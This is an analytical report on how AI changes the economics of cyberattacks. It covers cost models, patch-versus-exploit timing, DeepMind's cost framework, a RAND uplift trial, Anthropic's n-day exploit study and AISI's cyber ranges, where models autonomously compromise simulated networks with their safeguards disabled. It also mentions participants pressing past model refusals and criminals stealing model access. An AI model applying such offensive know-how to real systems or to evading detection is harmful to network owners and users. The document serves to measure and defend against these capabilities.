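An attacker who wants money has to earn more from the average attack than it costs. Herley (2016) stresses in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that this average must include failed attacks, and the costs must include finding victims and turning access into money.

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of earning $4,000, so it earns $200 on average. If each attempt costs $1,000, the attacker loses an average of $800 per target. If automation cuts the cost to $50, he makes an average of $150 per target, even though the attack works no better than before. Automation also makes more victims profitable to attack. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who spends $1,000 per attempt profits on average only from victims who would yield more than $20,000. Cutting the cost to $50 lowers that threshold to $1,000, and far more victims are likely to meet it.

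Long before language models, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) used this kind of reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. It argues that someone who attacks people en masse has to profit across all the attempts, not just the ones that succeed. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that customer's bank account. But learning the dog names of a million customers would cost far more than the information is worth, so attackers leave most of these accounts alone.

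Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach, such as spam, from those that require effort for each victim. In the second kind, the attacker reaches far fewer people and needs victims who are recognisably worth much more than average. A language model can take over much of this effort, as it can in spear phishing, so such attacks can become nearly as easy to repeat as spam.

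Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker therefore has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley notes that a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. But the attacker needs one success in 20 only because of what each attempt costs. If automation made one success in 1,000 enough, the sign would only have to be ten times as common, and a test about as good as a mammogram would be sufficient.

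Carlini and colleagues apply similar economics to language models. In their simple economic model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Honest researchers have also had little reason to look at obscure programs, so easy flaws have probably survived in them. If a language model can find these flaws for a few dollars, obscure programs become worth attacking.

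To test this, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them with serious flaws. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged this too expensive for a criminal in 2025. Companies with millions of users paid an average of about $500 for reports of comparable flaws, and a flaw that affects a few hundred people is presumably worth much less.

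Language models can also help attackers make more money from each victim. Criminals who use ordinary ransomware make the same threat to everyone, and it fails against people with good backups. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the published emails of about 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The model worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. A person could have found this too, but paying people to read the email of a million strangers would be too expensive to be worthwhile for a criminal.

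Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, which again limits who could profit from it. But prices were falling quickly. GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the same emails, and it cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

Carlini and colleagues expected criminals to benefit much more than states, which already have the money and staff for tailored attacks. Later cases make that expectation look too narrow. Vapor Panda's ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organisations suggests that at least some spies also care how much money and staff time each target takes.

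### The race between patch and exploit

A security fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows everyone else where the flaw is. An n-day attack therefore depends on whether the attacker can build a working exploit before defenders install the fix. Suppose 10,000 systems have a flaw on the day its fix comes out. The table shows how many are still open to attack when a working exploit arrives, for slow and fast defenders. All the numbers are invented.

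| Exploit arrives after | Half of the remaining owners install the fix each week | Half of the remaining owners install the fix each day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 625 systems open | Almost none |
| 4 days | 6,730 | 625 |
| 1 day | 9,057 | 5,000 |
| 1 hour | 9,959 | 9,715 |

Against slow defenders, an attacker who writes an exploit in one day instead of 28 finds more than 14 times as many unpatched systems with the same exploit. Cutting the time to an hour adds only another 10%. Against fast defenders, going from a day to an hour nearly doubles the number. Very fast exploit writing therefore matters most against organisations that patch quickly, possibly including some that used to be relatively safe from n-days.

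Automating the comparison of old and new code, as exploit_agent did, shortens this interval. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that such agents can write and launch exploits within hours of a patch. In the PaperCut campaign, four days was evidently fast enough. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes the resulting problem for defenders, who have to release patches that also give attackers valuable intelligence.

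The faster an attacker moves through a network, the less time defenders have to remove him. In the Conti ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, they had 57 days between the opening of the infected file and the ransomware. A hypothetical security team that takes six hours to act on an alert would have had ample time to respond. The same team would be too late to stop an intruder who gains administrator access in under three hours, as the FBI says some ARTEX users have done, or within minutes, as in one PaperCut intrusion.

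### DeepMind's cost collapse argument

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their method of assessing AI on what they call the cost collapse argument. If AI automates parts of the expensive stages, such as vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering, attackers with fewer resources can carry out the whole attack. The researchers therefore think the main cyber risk of advanced AI is that it could make expensive, slow or difficult stages cheaper, faster or easier.

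How much an attacker saves depends heavily on which stage becomes cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, again with invented numbers: $7,000 to develop the exploit, $2,000 to spread through the network and $1,000 for everything else. An AI system that does "everything else" for free lowers the total to $9,000. One that cuts the cost of the exploit by 90% lowers it to $3,700. Spreading through the network is then the new bottleneck, at more than half of the total. This is Amdahl's law applied to money instead of time, and it means a list of bottlenecks can go out of date when a new model comes out.

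To track such changes, Rodriguez and colleagues propose something like a consumer price index for cyberattacks. They assembled a basket of seven typical kinds of attack, based partly on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then searched Mandiant's records of past intrusions for the expensive stages and asked experts to estimate relative costs. Testing a model at those stages should indicate how much it lowers the cost of each kind of attack. The researchers acknowledge that these cost estimates are subjective and depend on context.

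The researchers' own results only partly fitted the argument. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers with speed and scale and did not yet offer breakthrough abilities. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, solving 40% of the challenges. It solved about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, which is one of the resource-intensive stages that the argument is mostly about. The exploits that attackers have since built with AI suggest that this stage now takes fewer resources too, though nobody has published figures on what those attackers spent.

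Investigators in 2026 saw attackers mostly use familiar methods, which supports the emphasis on cost. The argument is weaker as a reason to neglect new capabilities, because a large enough fall in cost can give attackers capabilities they didn't have before. If only three governments could afford a certain attack and its price drops to $1,000, nearly everyone else gains a new capability.

The argument also assumes that attackers are limited by the resources the technical stages require. They often are, but they also have to avoid detection for long enough, get paid and pay for their models.

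### Noise

Agents try many things quickly, and each attempt can leave a trace. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that each action in a network has a one-in-1,000 chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on. A careful human intruder who takes 200 actions would face an 18% chance of discovery, and an agent that takes 3,000 would face a 95% chance. Retries make an agent much more reliable, but they also raise its chance of discovery. This explains the trade of stealth for speed that Google's November report describes.

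A criminal can often accept that trade, since being thrown out of one network matters little when he is attacking hundreds. An espionage group that wants to read a ministry's email for years loses much more if it is caught. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use the current frameworks selectively, because the frameworks are noisy and hallucinate.

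Defenders have started to use the noise to detect attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the frameworks can generate malicious code on demand and use it only once, which should make searching for files known from earlier attacks less useful. Google has instead deployed detection rules for ARTEX based on behaviour and volume of activity. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, told the magazine that unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in activity can expose an intruder, even one who signs in with a valid password.

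Defenders would be unwise to count on automated attacks staying noisy. Google expects stealth to improve, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's relatively good score at operational security suggests that models are not inherently bad at hiding. An attacker could also tell an agent to work slowly, though the attacker would then lose some of the speed advantage. Even a noisy intruder may succeed by finishing in an hour, because an alarm only helps if somebody responds before the attack is over.

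### Cashing out

Thieves who steal bank passwords still have to get the money out. Herley describes how banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be recalled, often without knowing what they are part of. Each mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices. Herley concludes that recruiting mules limits the password-stealing business much more than stealing passwords does, and he notes that stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. If a gang has only enough mules to empty 50 accounts a month, using an AI agent to steal 5,000 passwords instead of 500 doesn't increase the amount the gang can cash out itself.

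This limit is strongest for bank fraud. Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin had already changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. An extortionist who collects in cryptocurrency has less need for mules. Spies do not have to cash out. Their equivalent problem is reading what they have stolen, and the GTG-1002 group had Claude do much of that reading.

Criminals who target ordinary people can earn very little per victim. Herley cites 2011 research in which buyers paid $100 to $180 for access to 1,000 infected computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a model operated a bank's website well enough to make a transfer, at a cost of $3. Because that is far more than access to such a computer sold for, automating these attacks is profitable only if the model also finds something more valuable on the machine, such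 as material for blackmail, or becomes much cheaper to run.

### The price of model access

Attackers must either pay for models or steal access to them, and many now steal it. The National CIO Review reports that underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Mandiant dealt with several cases of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on a victim's cloud account at the victim's expense. According to TechRadar, the fraudulent bills exceeded $100,000 a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before the victim regained control.

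Criminals resell such access through underground shops at 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. The $3 bank transfer used about a million tokens, so it would cost roughly 10 cents to $25 at these prices. One seller charges five times the normal rate for prompts longer than 100,000 tokens. This can make agents more expensive to run, because their prompts include a record of what they have already done, which can grow very long.

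Rising prices suggest that access to good models constrains attackers, but theft shifts much of the cost to someone else. Attackers can also avoid the market by running a free model on their own machines, or spend less by using a cheap commercial model, as many ARTEX users did.

### Automated defence

Defenders can use the same tools. In the patching example above, suppose attackers cut the time they need from 28 days to one. If defenders still halve the number of open systems every week, the number left open rises from 625 to 9,057. If they halve it every day instead, 5,000 are left open. That undoes a good part of the attackers' gain but still leaves eight times as many systems open as before.

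Google argues that people working by hand cannot keep up with automated attacks. In *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), it presents Gemini as part of the answer, in a service that, according to ETV Bharat, finds and fixes flaws before attackers can use them. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the service, but the difference in speed between automated attacks and manual work also supports it.

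Amdahl's law applies to defenders as well. A model may write a fix in minutes, but a hospital still has to test it and find a time to restart its machines. Attackers' automation can also add to the human work of defense. For example, defenders had to check the broken PHP exploits that appeared in October.

Some software also has nobody to defend it. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws they had found in Chrome extensions, only one developer replied, and he fixed his extension.

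## How is the uplift from automation measured?

To measure the uplift from automation, researchers need to know how much time AI saves an attacker, how much skill it replaces, how many human decisions it removes, and how much each successful attack costs. They have tried estimating the cost of each stage of past attacks, giving people hacking problems with and without AI, timing models on known flaws, and letting agents attack simulated networks without help. Each method measures only some of these quantities.

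### Pricing the stages of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a framework to track the fall in attack costs that they warn about. It has four steps:

1. *Collect typical attacks.* The researchers filled their basket with seven kinds of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. *Find the bottlenecks.* The researchers looked for these in each kind of attack.
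3. *Test a model at those bottlenecks.* The tests should reveal whether AI does the expensive work faster, more reliably, with less expertise or against more targets.
4. *Calculate a cost score.* The score combines the test results into an estimate of how much the model could lower the cost of an attack.

In the second step, ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to test them, estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

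| Stage | Average share of the total cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

If AI halved the cost of weaponization, these attacks would become about 18% cheaper on average. Halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. But these averages cover only 13 attacks, so a single case can change them a lot. The average cost of actions on objectives was $525,000, and it fell to $16,500 when the researchers left out the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

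The estimates also assume a well-paid expert who starts from nothing and has to build what a criminal can often buy or download, so weaponization probably takes up less of an ordinary criminal's budget. And the researchers chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, so cheap and common attacks may have different bottlenecks.

For the third step, the researchers used 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a test system and find a hidden piece of text. The company that supplied them, Pattern Labs, had never published them, so a model could not have seen the answers in training. With 30 commands per challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. That result is useful only as a baseline from early 2025. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level challenges set by the British government's AI Security Institute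 (AISI). A year later Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The fourth step is the least developed. Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a heat map of where costs might fall, but did not estimate the cost of an attack with and without AI. Success rates are hard to convert into costs. For example, Gemini solved 30% of the malware challenges. If an expert could finish those in an hour but would need weeks for the rest, the model would save an attacker almost nothing. Calculating a cost score requires data on how long each task takes a person. It also requires data on how a person and a model perform together, which these tests did not examine.

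### A trial with human participants

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people AI, withhold it from others and compare the results. AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

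The challenges formed three attack chains, which participants had to work through from beginning to end. Together they covered operating inside networks, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

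These differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. If the participants were split evenly by skill as well as by access to AI, each group had about 39 people, and a gap in completion rates would have to reach roughly 20 percentage points to be significant (the exact figure depends on how many people finish). So the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. Outside the laboratory, a gain of that size would let 180 more of every 1,000 novices who wanted to attack somebody complete a simple attack.

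The speed figures have another problem, because they include only people who finished. If AI helps some weaker participants finish a challenge they would otherwise have abandoned, they will probably be slow and lower the average speed of the group with AI. The 2.2-fold figure could therefore understate how much time AI saves a given novice. It could also be due to chance, since few people finished.

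Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, in contrast to "execution" uplift, a boost at every step. AI seems to have given novices basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Onboarding alone does little for an attacker who gets stuck at a later step, but it could still increase the number of attackers over time, since people who have learned the basics can keep practising.

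The models' safeguards slowed some participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up questions. An attacker who uses a model without safeguards avoids this delay.

Participants also couldn't look for an easier victim. The FortiGate attacker, for example, could keep trying firewalls until he found weak passwords. A trial in which everyone faces the same systems can't measure how much AI helps with that strategy.

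The trial is decent evidence that AI models from 2025 did not turn the typical novice into a capable attacker within a few challenges, but much weaker evidence about late 2026. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, so the trial could not have detected a small improvement on them. Models have also improved a lot since August 2025, when GPT-5, the newest model that Aguirre and colleagues name, came out. The participants also still had to do much of the work themselves. A novice who gets advice from a model has to understand the advice, carry it out and notice when it is wrong. If an agent can do the whole chain by itself, the novice's lack of skill matters much less.

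RAND's researchers changed their assessment within a month of publishing the trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people on such tasks and concluded that AI as of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. This comparison doesn't directly measure what a novice achieves with an agent. A novice still has to get access to the agent, set it up and choose a victim, but these steps are much easier to learn than writing an exploit, especially now that attackers can download frameworks like ARTEX.

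### Timing models on known flaws

One way to study weaponization, the most expensive stage in the DeepMind estimates, is to measure how long a model takes to turn a security fix into a working exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They first tested six Claude models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Each model received the source code change, a severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. Each attempt ended when the model signaled that it was done or had used three million tokens.

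The models first had to trigger the flaw and crash the program. The crash counted only if it happened in the old version and not in the fixed one, so a model got no credit for triggering a different bug. Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for 2 of the 18 flaws, the later Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview for 14.

A crash by itself gives an attacker little, so the researchers then asked for exploits that took control of the program. To prove control, a model had to read a random secret from a file that web-page code should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview produced eight such exploits, Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each. Opus 4.8 had come close to Mythos Preview on the crash test, so testing only whether models could find and trigger the flaw would have missed most of the difference between them.

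Xiao and colleagues also gave three of the models 50 attempts at crashing the program with each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 50 attempts for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one. An attacker can leave a model that consistent to work without checking whether it has failed.

The second experiment used 21 flaws in the kernel of Microsoft Windows, the core of the operating system. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and used eight of them to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. No other model gained complete control, though Opus 4.8 came close several times. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Such ratings reflect what human researchers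 find worth the effort, so defenders who use them to decide what to patch first may have to reconsider.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues timed the fastest successful attempt for each flaw, starting when that attempt began. The 12-hour figure therefore applies to an attacker who works on every flaw at once and makes several attempts at each. An attacker with enough money could realistically do this, but one who ran the attempts one after another would need much longer.

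Xiao and colleagues compare this with past attacks to show how much time it saves. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix in 2017, and in a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. These intervals are a poor measure of labour because they include the time before anybody decided to work on the flaw and the time an attacker spent preparing a campaign. An exploit that appeared after a month may have taken an expert three days. A fair estimate of the hours saved would require experts to work on the same 39 flaws under the same conditions, but the study has no such comparison group.

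The comparison with defenders is more convincing. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and the median delay for these flaws was 19 days. Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit about 18 days before users could install the update, so even people who update on the day of release could be attacked first. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues cite a typical schedule for Microsoft's automatic patching service, in which an update takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's machines and the forced restart comes on day 11.

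Xiao and colleagues also write that a lone operator could now do this with "no specialized expertise". That may be true, but they did not test it. Specialists at Anthropic selected the flaws, prepared the files and built the software that ran the models and checked their work. Exploit_agent, the framework that Google found in November, is better evidence because somebody outside an AI company had automated much the same process, though nobody knows how skilled the builder was.

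Even with a working exploit, attackers still have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests used the browser's code-running component by itself rather than the whole browser, and the Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has a limited account on the machine. The researchers had also switched off the models' safeguards, and Mythos Preview, which produced most of the exploits, was not yet widely available. The improvement was much smaller with the public models.

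### Unattended runs on a simulated network

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can link the stages of an attack. The range simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must explore the network, steal passwords, exploit flaws and move from machine to machine. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack is divided into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so that a failed run still shows how far the agent got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

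In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, finishing 3 of 10 runs.

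Ten runs are too few for close comparisons. A model that completes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. The safer conclusion is that no model could finish the range before April and that two could soon afterwards.

Success on single tasks also poorly predicted success on the whole attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each solved roughly 70% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time, but at first they finished only 20 to 30% of their runs on the range.

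Counting only complete runs can understate how much an agent helps a skilled attacker. An agent that stops at step 22 has done a large part of an expert's work, and the expert could get past the obstacle and let the agent continue. AISI did not test this kind of cooperation. The completion rate is more relevant for a novice who can't get the agent past step 22.

The range allows a rough cost comparison. At the salary in the DeepMind estimates, an expert costs about $250 an hour, so 20 hours of work would cost $5,000. AISI reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a run of 100 million tokens, the limit it set, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, an agent that finished one run in 50 would still be slightly cheaper than the expert. This comparison leaves out supervision and assumes that failed runs do no harm, although on a real network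 each failure could alert the victim.

A low price per run helps only if some runs succeed. AISI also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also older. The savings are clearer on small tasks. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

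The Last Ones lacks much of what makes real intrusions difficult. Nobody monitors the network, no security tools block the agent, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would raise an alarm. AISI also planted the flaws that make the attack possible. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access. A separate study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), found that an agent took over both of the simulated networks it attacked when no defender opposed it.

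### A harder range

AISI responded by building ranges with better security. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

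On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. To solve it, the agents had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times and costs.

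| Model | Range | Completed runs | Median time and cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | No successes |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | No successes |
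| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every finished run succeeded, so the cost per success is the same as the cost per run. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models devise new techniques for problems they encountered during the runs, which is relevant to new-capability uplift as well as automation.

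A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI had intended. The agents could reach protected internal systems from the start without breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. AISI also turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Some of these differences would make a real company harder to attack than the range, but neglected old systems would often make it easier.

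Zero Energy had automated security software on its machines, so the models overcame one of the obstacles missing from The Last Ones. But no person or AI system responded to alerts, and the median run took over 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team plenty of time to act. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

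AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test, so the public versions would be harder to use for attacks. How long the safeguards offer protection depends partly on open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models during 2027.

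### Cyber time horizons

Ranges are expensive to build, and AISI has used only a few of them. To track progress over time, it uses a larger set of short, self-contained tasks to measure each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It then estimates a model's time horizon from its success rate on tasks of different lengths.

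Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model may take more or less time, so a horizon measures how much expert work a model can replace rather than how much time it saves.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizons of the leading models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

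Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend. Starting from 16 minutes, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months takes almost two years to reach eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks above eight hours, every time, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, so this overstates the jump somewhat.)

This success made the measurement less useful. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and if a model rarely fails, AISI can't tell how quickly its reliability would fall on longer tasks. To keep the results measurable and comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit on The Last Ones. Without the cap, the newest models in that study succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The estimates for long tasks also rest on only those six and on few human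 timings. It remains unclear whether the two models began a faster trend or represent a one-time jump.

### What the methods measure

Human decisions are the hardest of the four quantities to measure. In the ranges, people make no decisions between the start and the end of an attack, while in the RAND trial they stayed in charge throughout. Most attackers seem to work in between, like the GTG-1002 operators, who approved each major step in a few minutes. Nobody has published a test that varies how often a person may intervene and counts the extra successes.

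| Method | Time saved | Skill replaced | Human decisions removed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage costs (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Expert days per stage without AI; no measured saving with it | Difficulty of the challenges a model solves alone | Not measured | The aim of the method, but no prices with AI published |
| Human trial (Aguirre and colleagues) | Finishers 2.2 times as fast (novices) and 1.4 times as fast (technical); not significant | Completion up 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants on the easiest chain; generally not significant | None; people directed the work | Not among the main results |
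| Known flaws (Xiao and colleagues) | First Firefox exploit in under an hour; no human group for comparison | Exploit writing; not tested with novices | All, but only while building the exploit | About $2,000 per Windows exploit |
| Unattended runs (AISI) | About 20 expert hours of work in The Last Ones; no direct human comparison for Zero Energy | Most of an intrusion, once the agent has network access | All between start and finish; people set the goal | $168 to $429 on Zero Energy |
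| Time horizons (AISI) | Not measured; the horizon is the length of the task for a person | Expert tasks of up to 12 hours | All within a single task | Not reported; each attempt has a token limit |

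## How is new capability measured, and how much has been found?

Researchers can measure automation by comparing AI with people doing the same task. Measuring new capability is harder because they have to show that no attacker, or almost none, could do the task before. Such a task might be finding a flaw nobody knew about, using a technique nobody had used, or breaking into a target no attacker had breached.

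| What might be new | How researchers test for it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A model searches real software, and the people who maintain the software confirm what it finds | Somebody may have known about the flaw and kept quiet |
| An attack technique | Analysts compare attackers' requests with a catalogue of known techniques, or study the traces an attack leaves | The catalogue has no entry for a truly new technique |
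| Success against a target that had resisted everyone | Researchers compare the model with top human experts | Attackers rarely publish their failures |

Previously unknown flaws are the easiest to count, but people report so many of them that finding one is usually weak evidence of a new capability. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, according to The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

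A new technique would matter more to defenders than a new flaw, since fixing one flaw wouldn't stop it. Success against a target that had resisted everyone would be the most direct evidence of new capability, but it is also the hardest to establish, because an intelligence agency that failed to break into a network will not announce it. Secrecy affects the other tests too. An agency may have been using a supposedly new flaw for years, so in practice "new" can only mean new to the public record.

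### How rare are the techniques attackers ask about?

Anthropic supplied data for Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security incidents. The data covered 793 people or groups Anthropic had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026 for misusing Claude in cyber operations. Anthropic matched their activity to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

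MITRE also lists known malware and attack tools, along with the techniques each one uses. To measure how rare each technique was, Verizon counted how many of these programs used it, on the theory that attackers rarely use a technique that few programs support. The median was 55 known programs per technique. Of the 9,897 observations, under 2.5% (fewer than 250) involved a technique used by one known program or none. One of these rare techniques was tampering with the firmware that runs before a computer's operating system starts.

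Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect. That seems right for these 793 actors, but they may not be the most worrying attackers. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them, at most seven, as high or critical risk. The sample also includes only people caught using Claude, and the most skilled attackers have a better chance of avoiding both Claude and detection.

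The method also could not have detected an unknown technique. If an attacker had asked Claude for help with a technique nobody had ever used, an analyst sorting requests by ATT&CK technique would have had to put it under the closest existing entry, where it might look ordinary, or leave it out. Either way, the median would have stayed at about 55. Verizon acknowledges this limit and says that "rare" here means uncommon within the catalogue, "not novel techniques altogether".

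New flaws also don't show up in the data, since exploiting one usually counts as a familiar technique. The study is therefore good evidence that most attackers ask for help with familiar techniques, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could help with anything else.

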